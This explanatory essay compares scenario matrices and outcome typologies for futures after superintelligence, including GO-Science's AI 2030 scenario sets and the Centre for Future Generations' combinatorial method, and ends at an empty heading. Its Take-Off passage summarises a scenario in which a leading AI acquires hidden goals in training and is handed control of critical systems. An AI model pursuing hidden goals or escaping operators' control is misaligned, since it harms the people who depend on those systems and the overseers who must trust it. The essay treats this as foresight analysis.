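# Scenario matrices and outcome typologies for the aftermath of superintelligence

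## What these schemes are and how to test one

Since the early 2000s, philosophers, physicists, computer scientists and government foresight teams have published sets of scenarios for what might follow the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field of thought. Some authors take a few open questions, such as who is in control, and describe the world that would result from each combination of answers. Others simply list outcomes, ranging from shared abundance to human extinction.

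In one possible future, a superintelligence carries out the orders of one country's government, and that country's citizens are rich. What kind of outcome is this?

In the physicist Max Tegmark's list of twelve scenarios, as summarized in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), the closest to this future is "Enslaved God". Humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce technology and wealth, with good or bad results depending on the humans. The match is loose because an AI can obey without being confined. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, has no obvious place for this future, because AI remains a tool in its milder worlds and nobody controls the superintelligent machines in its extreme ones.

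The description omits the distinction that interests the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. If the government in the example has that much power over the whole world, the outcome is a singleton. If another country also has a superintelligence and neither country can overrule the other, the outcome is multipolar, meaning that several independent powers persist. The citizens may be equally rich in both cases.

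These answers don't contradict one another, because Tegmark's entry depends on whether humans hold the AI captive, while Bostrom's term depends on how many powers remain at the top. Somebody who cares mainly about how people in all the other countries fare would want another scheme.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. AGI comes before superintelligence or coincides with it, although writers often use the two terms interchangeably, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) points out. Definitions also vary between authors. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), requires a superintelligence to be more capable than large organisations of humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research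 organisation RAND (2026), counts a system as AGI if it performs most economically valuable work at or above human level.

The choice of definition affects how cases are sorted. A machine that outthinks every individual scientist but is outperformed by a large laboratory is a superintelligence on the usual definition but not on DeepMind's. No definition of this kind guarantees the riches in the example. Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

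An AI is aligned when it pursues the aims a stated person or group intends or values. The person, group or set of values it serves is its principal, and the word "aligned" is incomplete without a named principal. In the example the principal is a government, so the AI can be perfectly aligned and still do terrible things to everyone outside the country or to dissidents inside it.

A scenario describes a possible future to think through, without claiming that it will happen. An outcome typology sorts possible futures by the kind of world they end in. Many schemes start from critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome but whose direction nobody knows. An axis is one of these uncertainties drawn as a line between two extreme values, such as "one power" and "many powers".

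The last term, end state, means a world described as settled, without the history that led to it. The example is an end state because it doesn't specify whether the government built the AI, stole it or fought a war over it. Foresight practitioners sometimes use the term more narrowly, for the extreme value at one end of an axis.

### Forecasts, scenario sets and typologies

Authors in this field make three different products, and readers often judge one by the standards of another.

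A forecaster attaches probabilities to events, which helps people decide how much to commit to something and by when. Her forecasts are no use if they are badly calibrated, for example if the things she calls 20% likely happen half the time. She also has to state each event exactly, because similar events can get very different estimates. Sarma and colleagues report a large survey of AI researchers in which the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though a newspaper might well report the two as the same event. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, with human researchers directing and checking it.) Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, adds that surveys record what people think but not why, so all the estimates could be wrong in the same way.

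Even a well-calibrated forecast is of limited use to someone who has to act. Sarma and colleagues give the example of an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening. She can infer little from that about whether anything she does would change the probability.

Scenario sets are for that official, who can use them to try out a plan in a wide range of possible futures. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for policy teams from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), contrasts this work with forecasting. Most forecasting models extend past trends and assume that the system keeps working the same way, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes. Scenario writers look at how the system might change and don't assign probabilities. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where staff prepare for a crisis over Taiwan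 without first agreeing how likely it is. A scenario can therefore be useful even if it never happens, but a set fails if its worlds are so alike that every plan does equally well in all of them.

A typology sorts outcomes so that people who argue about the future can tell whether they mean the same one. Social scientists routinely build typologies, and *Putting Typologies to Work* (Collier, LaPorte and Seawright, 2012) treats them as tools for forming concepts and for measurement. Including an improbable outcome doesn't make a typology wrong, just as including a rare compound doesn't make a chemist's table of possible compounds wrong.

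Aaronson and Barak modeled their worlds on a 1995 typology by the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo. He described five worlds that correspond to different answers to open mathematical questions about which problems computers can solve efficiently. His typology is unusually clean because the answers exclude one another and one of them is already true, whether or not anyone ever proves it. Aaronson and Barak say their own worlds are less clear-cut, and that we could end up in a mixture of them, end up in something they don't describe, or move from one to another over time. They also decline to give probabilities.

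On the forecasting site Metaculus, 245 forecasters answered *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). They put 29.9% on "Futurama", where AI does for humanity roughly what the industrial revolution did, 26.3% on "AI-Dystopia", where a change of similar size is markedly for the worse, and 18.3% on "Singularia", where AIs act as benevolent gods. But Aaronson and Barak had remarked that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. This is a serious defect in a forecast, because the choice between the two answers may depend only on an onlooker's values, and nobody can score the question until someone decides whose view counts. Together, those two answers hold 56.2% of the probability.

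The opposite mistake is to read a scenario set as a forecast, for instance by assuming that each of four scenarios has a 25% chance. The way planners build these sets doesn't support that assumption.

### Five tests

Five tests are enough to find most of the faults in these schemes. They are standard requirements for any classification, or close variants of them, and you can apply them without knowing anything about AI.

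A scheme has full *coverage* if every relevant world has a place in it. A form that offers only "single", "married" and "divorced" fails this test because it has no box for a widow. An author may decide which worlds are relevant. Three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios are worlds in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and a narrower scheme could reasonably leave them out. The most common gap is in the middle, between utopia and dystopia. Avin borrows a phrase from the biologist Drew Endy, "the half pipe of doom", for discussions that focus only on those extremes. Adding a box marked "other" makes any scheme pass this test, but it explains nothing about the worlds placed there.

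*No world should fit in more than one category.* A bookshop with one shelf for novels and another for books about war has two places for *War and Peace*. Overlap often means that a scheme combines two questions. The economist Albert Hirschman divided people's responses to a failing firm or organisation into exit, voice and loyalty, but a customer can complain and then leave. Asking separately whether she complains and whether she leaves gives four cases that don't overlap. The same fix works for several lists of AI outcomes.

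*Independence* means that each axis can vary without the other changing. Floor area and number of rooms are not independent axes for sorting houses, because hardly any tiny house has twenty rooms. GO-Science requires independence because related axes produce worlds too similar to be worth comparing, and it suggests pairing a technological change with a social one. If one corner of the grid is merely unlikely, the typology is still usable, but a forecaster shouldn't treat the corners as equally probable. If a corner is contradictory, the grid describes only three possible worlds instead of four. With AI the two cases can be hard to tell apart, since people disagree about whether, for example, humans could stay in control of something much cleverer than they are.

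*Each axis should have a single meaning.* A restaurant guide that gives one mark for food and service together can't place a restaurant with superb cooking and rude waiters. GO-Science broke this rule in its own worked example, a study of how British society might change by 2050. One axis ran from low to high "growth and tech progress", and the other combined social cohesion with trust in institutions. A country with rapid technical progress and a stagnant economy has no clear position on that grid. GO-Science did this on purpose, using a method that lets planners merge related uncertainties into one overarching axis. Merging them makes the picture simpler but leaves "high" without an exact meaning.

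A good scheme keeps its factual dividing lines separate from judgements of good and bad. Bostrom's singleton passes this test easily. It can be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine, and he allows that it may be good, bad or neutral, so people with opposed politics can still agree on whether something is a singleton. Futurama and AI-Dystopia do worse because their technical assumptions are similar, and much of the difference between them is whether the outcome is judged good or bad. To avoid this problem, GO-Science tells planners not to give a cheerful name to the world they prefer or a grim one to the world they dislike.

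This last test allows value judgements, as long as the author gives each one its own line and says whose it is. Readers need these judgements to choose which future to work towards. Anyone could check whether the citizens in the example are rich, but a citizen and a neighbour would disagree about whether the outcome is good.

How much a failure matters depends on what the scheme is for. For a forecaster, the probabilities of the listed worlds should add up to less than 100% if a world is missing, and can add up to more if one appears twice. A typology's only job is to sort outcomes, and it does that badly if it fails the test of coverage or overlap. Planners may knowingly fail both. GO-Science tells its users that there are always more scenarios than an exercise can hold, and that no single scenario will come true but parts of several probably will. Four vivid worlds with gaps between them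 can still show that a policy fails in two of them. I would be stricter with planners on the other three tests, because a muddled axis misleads people in a workshop as much as anyone else.

Passing all five tests doesn't prove that a scheme is good either. A scheme with the two categories "humans survive" and "humans do not survive" covers every outcome without overlap, but it puts the rich citizens of the example in the same category as the inmates of a human zoo.

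### The schemes in order of date

The field borrowed from general planning both the grid of worlds made by crossing axes and the longer procedure of listing many factors and removing inconsistent combinations. Among the schemes made for advanced technology, Bostrom's note on the singleton is based on remarks he published in 2002, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes outcomes with one dominant power from those with many. In 2016, Vincent Müller and Bostrom published a survey that asked experts how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. Tegmark set out twelve scenarios in *Life 3.0* (2017). Other authors have graded outcomes by how much control humans keep, or divided the good ones by whom the AI serves. Aaronson and Barak posted their five worlds in April 2023, and nine months later Metaculus opened a question on them that closes at the end of 2049.

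## Two axes and four worlds: the scenario matrix

Many of the four-box pictures of the future in business and government reports come from a method that began at the oil company Shell. *The current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of scenario techniques, credits Pierre Wack with creating the method in the 1970s and Peter Schwartz with popularizing it in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). By 2007, according to the review, consultants used it by default for all their scenario work.

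The method belongs to a school called intuitive logics. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) compares it with two other schools, whose members look for the most probable scenarios and rely on experts in quantitative modelling. Users of intuitive logics discuss as a group whether a chain of events is plausible, meaning that the group finds it broadly reasonable, and do not consider its probability.

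### From a pile of notes to four stories

Suppose a city's planners want to know what its centre might be like in twenty years. They first agree on that focal question and its date.

Next the group collects driving forces, the things that could push the answer one way or the other. Each person writes some down alone, one to a slip of paper, before the group pools them. The pile can get large. One sample slip in the teaching slides by Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, is numbered 124. The group then sorts the slips into clusters. In the slides, eight slips about things like interest rates, zoning and the supply of cheap land become a single factor, "level of growth in inner city housing". For each cluster, the group describes two extreme but plausible outcomes, perhaps a building boom and twenty years of empty lots.

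The planners then rank the factors by charting how much each would affect the answer and how hard it is to predict. An ageing population may matter a great deal, but if everyone can predict it, it belongs in all the stories. The two factors that combine the most impact with the least predictability become the axes.

*N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) quotes a check for this stage from a 2011 textbook by Wright and Cairns. If any of the four combinations is implausible, the two factors aren't independent, and the planners should merge them and take a third factor from the chart as the new second axis. If the city's other axis were the number of construction jobs, for example, the pair would fail because a building boom with no builders at work is implausible. GO-Science allows 45 to 60 minutes for developing the axes, so a group can choose the four worlds for the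 rest of its project within an hour.

Crossing the axes gives four quadrants. The participants fill in details of work, housing, politics and so on for each one, then write a story that sets out what happens, in order, and why. In the basic method, the stories leave out the organisation that wants the scenarios and describe forces outside its control. Its managers then ask how it would fare. This suits a housing department better than a government that might build a superintelligence, because that government would be one of the main causes of whichever world came about.

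Finally, the planners choose signposts, early events that would suggest which world is coming. A run of abandoned building projects might be one. In *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017) study how organisations can use finished scenarios to look for such weak signals.

### Frase's four futures

Peter Frase, an editor at the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, published a matrix of four worlds there in 2012 and expanded it into a short book, *Four Futures* (Frase 2016). He assumes in all four that AI and robots replace so many jobs that waged labour ends (Oxfam, *Book Review*), and that capitalism ends too (quoted in P2P Foundation, *Book of the Day*). The worlds differ in whether there is abundance or scarcity, which depends largely on climate change, and in whether society is equal or hierarchical.

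| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

Under communism, as Ramapo College's *Four Futures* summarizes it, survival takes so little effort that capital and labour stop mattering. Machines are just as productive under rentism, but a small elite owns the technology and the patents and charges everyone else for access. The New Statesman considers this the closest of the four to the present. Frase thinks some people might still have jobs in that world, because many powerful people enjoy having power over others for its own sake. Under socialism, the state rebuilds infrastructure in a damaged environment and shares out the burdens fairly. Under exterminism, the rich keep the benefits of automated production and everyone else suffers the ecological destruction.

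Frase began from Rosa Luxemburg's choice between socialism and barbarism. His second axis divides each in two, giving two kinds of socialism in the equal column and two kinds of barbarism in the hierarchical column. Most of his readers will know which column they prefer, and the name "exterminism" breaks GO-Science's rule against giving grim names to the worlds one dislikes. This does little harm because the book is openly political. Someone who thinks some hierarchy is justified could rename the boxes and still use them.

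"Abundance" is more troublesome. A family that can't afford the patent owners' prices lives in scarcity, even in a world the grid labels abundant. The axis has a single meaning only if "abundance" refers to what a society could produce, regardless of who gets it.

The other axis also has a gap when applied to superintelligence, because Frase's hierarchy is only among people. If an AI ruled over all humans and treated them alike, they would be equal to one another and equally powerless, so that world could defensibly go in either column. Frase didn't need to settle this because he was writing about automation under human owners, but anyone applying his grid to a later stage of AI would need to.

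### The OECD's axes

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) organised a meeting around four scenarios for the global governance of AI. Officials from member and non-member countries discussed them with business and trade union representatives. The meeting lasted a day and a half and followed the Chatham House Rule, which bars people from revealing who said what (OECD, 2024). The scenarios came from the work of an expert group that had also identified and prioritised over 100 possible benefits, risks and policy imperatives in its first year (OECD, 2025).

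One axis of the matrix is "safety and responsibility" and the other is "inclusion and access". The OECD describes an ideal scenario that has both, two "suboptimal" scenarios in which governments favour one at the expense of the other, and a "worst-case scenario" that has neither.

The planners could have known this before they wrote the stories. Safety and access are both good, so if the value of a world, v(s, a), rises whenever safety (s) or access (a) rises, then v(high, high) must be the largest of the four values and v(low, low) the smallest, with the mixed worlds in between. The ranking follows from the choice of axes and provides no information about AI. GO-Science tries to prevent this by telling planners that the two ends of an axis "are not necessarily positive or negative".

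The choice of axes matters because people use scenarios to find out where a plan might go wrong. Each axis of the OECD's grid measures something desirable, so every participant wants to reach the same corner, and any policy that promotes both goods looks right. Two factual axes would leave more to argue about. Planners might ask whether a few countries or many can build the most capable AI, and whether governments inspect it before release. One official might think the world with few builders and strict inspection is the safest of the four, while another, from a country without such AI, might think it is the most oppressive.

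The two mixed worlds raise a real trade-off between safety and wide access. Strict safety rules might be so expensive that only the largest companies could comply, and wide access might put dangerous tools in the hands of careless people. Officials could usefully spend a day discussing this trade-off, though they could draw it with one axis instead of two.

The meaning of the axes also shifts. The OECD introduces them as goals that a governance system can prioritise to varying degrees, but defines its worst case as a system that *achieves* neither. A system that gives safety the highest priority but fails to deliver it has no clear place on the grid.

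### Other sets of four

Scenario writers can easily build a value judgement into an axis by accident. The United Nations Development Programme's guide *Creative approach 2x2 scenarios* warns against vague extremes, but its example axis, "Pace of AI Adoption", runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". The axis leaves out adoption that is both rapid and uneven, which is a plausible outcome.

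Some recent sets of four worlds use one axis instead of two. In the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), progress in AI stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These are ranges on a single scale, so they can't overlap, and the question of whether two axes are independent doesn't arise. But the set covers only the speed of progress, so who controls the AI or benefits from it has to be analyzed separately.

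*AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, a report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists four overlapping scenarios: flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI and AGI. Two describe how capable AI becomes and two describe who leads, so a world in which an American company built AGI would fit two of them. A matrix would remove the overlap by putting AGI or no AGI on one axis and one leading country or several on the other.

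### Equal boxes, unequal odds

The four boxes of a scenario matrix are the same size, which can obscure large differences between the scenarios. In the worked example below, which uses invented numbers, one axis is singleton or multipolar and the other is aligned or misaligned.

If each axis has even odds and the two are independent, every cell has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If alignment instead has a 30% chance under a singleton and a 70% chance under many powers, perhaps because rivals inspect one another's systems, the probability of an aligned singleton falls to 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. A misaligned singleton rises to 35%, as does alignment under many powers, while misalignment under many powers falls to 15%.

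| World | No connection | Alignment likelier with many powers |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton, aligned | 25% | 15% |
| Singleton, misaligned | 25% | 35% |
| Multipolar, aligned | 25% | 35% |
| Multipolar, misaligned | 25% | 15% |

In both columns, the chances of a singleton and of alignment are each 50%. Experts surveyed about each axis separately would give identical answers in the two cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to ask how likely alignment is *if* there is a singleton.

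The difference affects what people should do. Suppose we learn that one country has pulled far ahead and will certainly become a singleton. In the first case the chance of alignment stays at 50%, while in the second it drops to 30%. Or suppose a treaty could cut the chance of a singleton from 50% to 20%. In the second case, the overall chance of alignment would rise to 62% (0.2 × 0.3 plus 0.8 × 0.7), if having many powers is what makes alignment more likely. But if a reckless race tends to produce both a single winner and a badly built AI, a treaty that divided up the winner's power afterwards would leave the AI as misaligned as before.

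Somebody else might believe the reverse, that a single power with no rivals can take its time over safety. That belief swaps the 30% and the 70%, which swaps the 15s and the 35s. Both people would draw the same matrix, although they disagree about whether to fear a singleton.

Wright and Cairns's check for independence only detects combinations that can't happen, so a matrix may pass it even if its axes are strongly connected. The matrix here would pass, because its least likely cell still has a 15% chance, and few planners would call that implausible.

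The example also doesn't define "aligned" for a world with more than one AI. If there are ten AIs and each has an independent 70% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are is under 3%. The 70% in the table therefore needs a definition, such as "most of the powerful AIs are aligned", before anyone can estimate it.

Planners have a principled reason for not assigning probabilities to scenarios. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook from the Singaporean Prime Minister's Office, cites the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties. Putting a number on an uncertainty would imply knowledge that planners don't have. Another economist, G. L. S. Shackle, proposed asking instead how hard it would be to believe each outcome, an approach that Wright, Cairns and colleagues consider a theoretical basis for intuitive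 logics. Unlike probabilities, which must add up to 100%, degrees of disbelief have no fixed total, so planners can add a fifth scenario without revising their judgements of the first four.

Shackle's approach justifies a matrix without percentages, but the axes are still connected. A planner may find a misaligned singleton much easier to believe in than an aligned one, and she can't record that difference in four equal boxes.

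Readers may still estimate the odds of a scenario when none are given. Wright and colleagues cite research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how imagining a sequence of events makes it seem more likely than it is. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a chance of about 33%. A reader who found each step plausible may well think the story is likelier than that. Writing several different stories partly offsets this effect, because each reminds readers that events could go differently.

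### The dispute among planners

Scenario specialists don't agree on what the axes are for. *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (van 't Klooster and van Asselt, 2006) draws on two years of observing professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. Textbooks recommend axes as a way to bring people with different views into one structure, but the study found that they didn't do this there. The futurists treated them in three ways, as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" or a "foundation". Axes used as a backbone remain part of the finished scenarios, while those used as a scaffold are dropped once the scenarios are built, so colleagues can agree on a pair of axes and still expect different things of the result. The OECD's statement that its matrix guided its scenarios without limiting them suggests that it used the axes as a scaffold. If so, faults in the axes matter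 less, as long as the writers did move beyond them.

In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) found a similar division within the intuitive logics school. They contrast two interpretations of the matrix, each with advantages and drawbacks, and warn that the method is harder to use than it looks.

Roth and colleagues object that the poles in many matrices fail the tests of coverage and overlap. They examine a published matrix on digital transformation. One axis runs from laissez-faire to "proactive" public policy, and neither term, in the sense meant here, covers a socialist command economy. The other axis contrasts two management styles that a company could combine. Treating each of the four poles as a separate yes-or-no question gives 16 worlds (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), of which the original matrix shows four. Roth and colleagues accept that two axes are enough when the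 poles are sound. "Singleton or multipolar" passes both tests if multipolar covers every world without a single top power. Frase's "equality or hierarchy" doesn't pass unless he says where one ends and the other begins, since most societies are somewhere between the two.

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns (2013), in *Does the intuitive logics method – and its recent enhancements – produce "effective" scenarios?*, identify three things that organisations want from scenarios: to understand how causes lead to events, to challenge conventional thinking, and to make better decisions. They conclude that the method and its enhancements are designed for the first two, and call the term "scenario planning" a misnomer.

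They found one extension that deals directly with decisions. According to their slides, planners list their objectives, rank every combination of strategy and scenario on each objective, add up each strategy's ranks and provisionally choose the strategy with the best total. This is more careful than the usual practice of giving each option a few ticks and crosses. But adding ranks across scenarios counts every scenario equally, which reintroduces the assumption of equal odds. In the worked example, a plan that does better in the two 35% worlds could tie with one that does better in the two 15% worlds.

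Even the second aim, shaking up people's thinking, is hard to achieve. According to the slides, standard scenarios tend to be "plausible but not very surprising", because people reason forward from familiar causes and whatever is in the news. The Oxfam reviewer makes the same complaint about ordinary two-by-two exercises, and adds that participants then spend too long thinking up memorable names. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns describe a remedy called backwards logic. The group starts with something the organisation wants, imagines it going extremely well or badly, and works back to what could have caused that. A government might start from losing the ability to switch off its own AI systems, and ask how that could have happened.

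Defenders of the matrix can reply that it was never meant to produce a complete set of worlds. Wack told colleagues at Shell in 1982 that the purpose of scenarios was "option creation", or coming up with choices nobody would otherwise have thought of. People can keep only a few ideas in mind, and a story makes consequences more concrete than a sixteen-row table does. On this view, four worlds that a minister remembers will help her make decisions more than a full list she never rereads. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* adds that the technique is quick and flexible.

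This defence is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Roth and colleagues note that other researchers have described evidence of scenario planning's benefits as scarce, and Wright, Cairns and colleagues observe that popular accounts mostly report successes. A fair test would give some groups four vivid worlds and others a fuller set, then compare their decisions. The defence also doesn't address the worlds' unequal odds, because a minister can remember a vivid world with a 15% chance as easily as one with a 35% chance.

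## Scenario sets built from many uncertainties

A scenario matrix covers only two questions, so planners who think ten questions matter have to drop most of them or merge them into vaguer ones. Morphological analysis removes this limit. Planners list every factor they consider important and the possible values of each, form all the combinations, and remove those with incompatible values. The remaining set is usually still too large to publish, so somebody has to cut it down again.

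### Checking pairs

Suppose planners want to describe worlds that contain a superintelligence, and they start with three questions. Is it held by one government, several governments, or anyone with a computer? Did AI become this capable slowly or fast? Is there a working system of international inspection? The answers give 3 × 2 × 2, or 12, combinations.

Twelve combinations are few enough to read through, but each extra yes-or-no question doubles the number. The planners therefore compare the values two at a time, which means checking 16 pairs in this example.

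| | Slow growth | Fast growth | Inspection works | No inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One government** | fits | fits | doubtful | fits |
| **Several governments** | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| **Anyone with a computer** | fits | fits | contradiction | fits |
| **Inspection works** | fits | fits | | |
| **No inspection** | fits | fits | | |

If anyone with a computer could run a superintelligence, inspectors would have to watch every computer in the world, so the planners strike out that pair. This removes two of the 12 combinations, one with slow growth and one with fast. They might also strike out the pair marked "doubtful", because a government with the only superintelligence has no rival that could make it admit inspectors. That would leave eight combinations. But this second cut is a guess about politics. Such a government might accept inspection to reassure its allies, so another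 group of planners might keep the pair.

Practitioners call the procedure cross-consistency assessment. Because it checks values in pairs, it can miss a contradiction that appears only when three are combined. For example, a government can combine any two of low taxes, high spending and no borrowing, but it can't do all three for long.

Connections between factors cause fewer problems here than in a scenario matrix, because planners can remove the pairs of outcomes that those connections make impossible. But planners still cannot mark a pair as possible but unlikely, just as they cannot in a matrix.

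### The British government's five worlds

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) came out of a hurried project for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The team consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each became an axis with two extreme values, which gives 32 combinations.

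For a second edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team tested each outcome against every other and eliminated the combinations it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, so the published set omits eight combinations that had passed the test.

The vote may not explain everything that is missing. Half of the 32 combinations have high global cooperation, yet no scenario in the first edition scores above 3 out of 5 on that axis. GO-Science says it deliberately avoided any largely favourable world, because the scenarios leave out British policy and most of the experts it spoke to thought AI would turn out well only if governments acted. The five troubled worlds therefore reflect an editorial decision and are not evidence that trouble is likely.

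For the second edition, published in June 2026, GO-Science kept broadly the same uncertainties but made job losses a separate axis. Six axes with two extremes each would produce 64 combinations, but the team doesn't describe a new grid. Instead, it rewrote the earlier scenarios, merged two of them, and added one called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In this scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, people still supervise most tasks, and the economy booms.

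| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores cover only what GO-Science considers plausible by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially more capable than the systems of 2026.

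Separating jobs from adoption was an improvement, because almost everyone could use AI even if few people lost their jobs. The security axis still combines two questions, whether AI systems do what their operators intend and how much harm people do with them. An obedient AI used by criminals therefore has no clear position on that axis.

All five scenarios stop in 2030, apart from a few paragraphs on how each might develop by 2040. They also exclude anything the British government might do, just as the basic matrix method leaves out the organisation that will use the scenarios. The first edition calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The exclusion is also hard to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, the allies that have agreed on shared safety standards include the Five Eyes countries, and therefore Britain.

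### How close Take-Off comes to superintelligence

Take-Off is the only scenario in the set that comes near superintelligence. From 2029, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but they have a substantial advantage only in certain areas, such as software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. That falls short of superintelligence in the usual sense. AI companies still pay people to record themselves doing tasks that are difficult for the systems. The narrative doesn't use the word "superintelligence", and it covers at most two years with these systems.

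Those years go badly because the leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, and its operators, who are in an arms race with China, dismiss the warning signs and give it control of critical systems. Looking ahead to 2040, GO-Science expects that without intervention most of the new wealth would go to the owners of computing infrastructure, energy and capital, and it mentions an existential threat as the most extreme case. The scenario stops there, at roughly the point where the aftermath of superintelligence would begin.

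The second edition dropped "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a world that had the top score for capability and a 4 for safety in the first. It merged that world with the more chaotic "Unpredictable Advanced AI" to make Take-Off, and cut the safety score to 1. Officials can no longer use the set to explore how the pension system would cope with superhuman AI that follows instructions, although nobody had shown that world to be incoherent.

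Users also cut scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own planning by assuming high capability, and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That was sensible for a department asking how hospitals should prepare for advanced AI, but it meant staff weren't testing plans against a slowdown.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

*Advanced AI Possible Futures* is a 2025 scenario set from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The team identified 25 parameters, though the published tables list only 22, and then kept nine.

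The Centre filtered factors mainly by causal independence. It dropped "upstream" factors, which matter mostly through their effect on some other factor, and "downstream" ones, which mostly follow from others. It classed a global economic crisis as upstream because it would act mainly by making AI development harder to fund, and job losses as downstream because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

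Three of the nine remaining questions are about AI capabilities and alignment. Can AI agents reliably carry out common office tasks? Can they make AI research at least three times faster? Does anyone know how to keep AI aligned once humans can no longer judge its work? Two more are about misuse: whether safeguards prevent it on a large scale, and whether powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are available. The last four are about competition: whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, whether America's lead over China is under a year, whether the two governments are in an escalating race, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

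Most of these definitions are precise enough for two people to apply them and get the same answer, which GO-Science's five-point scales don't guarantee. But none of the nine questions is about whether a superintelligence exists. The Centre also classed decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, as downstream, because superintelligence would probably provide one. This may be right, but it is one of the most disputed claims in the field, and the team settled it before forming any combinations.

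Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 (2⁹) combinations of answers. The Centre for Future Generations then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to exclude, and describes four of these pairs and triplets.

| Combination left out | The Centre's reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no alignment method that scales | Alignment matters less when AI is less capable |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, with no multilateral agreement | The first two can't both be true without an agreement |
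| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Less relevant to policy |
| Escalating US–China race without automated AI research | Unrealistic |

Only the front-runner rule is presented as excluding a contradiction, but the combination it excludes is consistent under the Centre's own definitions. The Centre counts the American lead as narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. If a Chinese company were two years ahead of everybody, the American lead would therefore count as narrow, and the world would also have a clear front-runner. The rule removes a world in which China is far ahead and no treaty exists. Such a world would interest most Western governments, and the team may not have noticed that the rule removes it.

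The Centre had different reasons for excluding harmless open-weight models. It says it left them out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. (The pairing printed next to this explanation is open-weight models with inadequate safeguards, which is probably a slip, since the Centre seems to have wanted to keep that case.) Both reasons are acceptable for a set of warnings. But a minister deciding whether to restrict open-weight models might see misuse in every scenario where such models are powerful and conclude that powerful open-weight models lead to misuse. That pattern is not evidence for a ban, because the Centre decided on it in advance.

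Applying the four rules together leaves 210 of the 512 combinations, though the Centre doesn't report a count. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes by asking whether changing one answer would alter the story enough to matter to a decision-maker. It chose ten partly to avoid overwhelming readers. The grouping had no explicit rules, and it reduced the set by a much larger factor than the exclusions did.

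The Centre revised the set again after consulting 20 experts, deliberately inviting nobody with a direct industry affiliation. Its first draft assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers suggested that the great powers might instead settle into a long standoff, so the published Arms Race scenario has both endings. The Centre also gave the Take-off scenario a more decentralised ending because Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's were competitive. The final set has five scenarios (Arms Race, Take-off, The Plateau, Big AI and Diplomacy), each of which branches into two endings.

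By then the scenarios no longer closely followed the 512 combinations, as the Centre for Future Generations acknowledges. It calls its approach "blended and pragmatic" and doesn't offer it as a method for others to copy. Publishing the exclusions was still useful because outsiders can dispute them one at a time. For example, someone who thinks that governments could race each other before AI speeds up research can restore that pair, which brings back 42 combinations.

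### Fifteen million combinations

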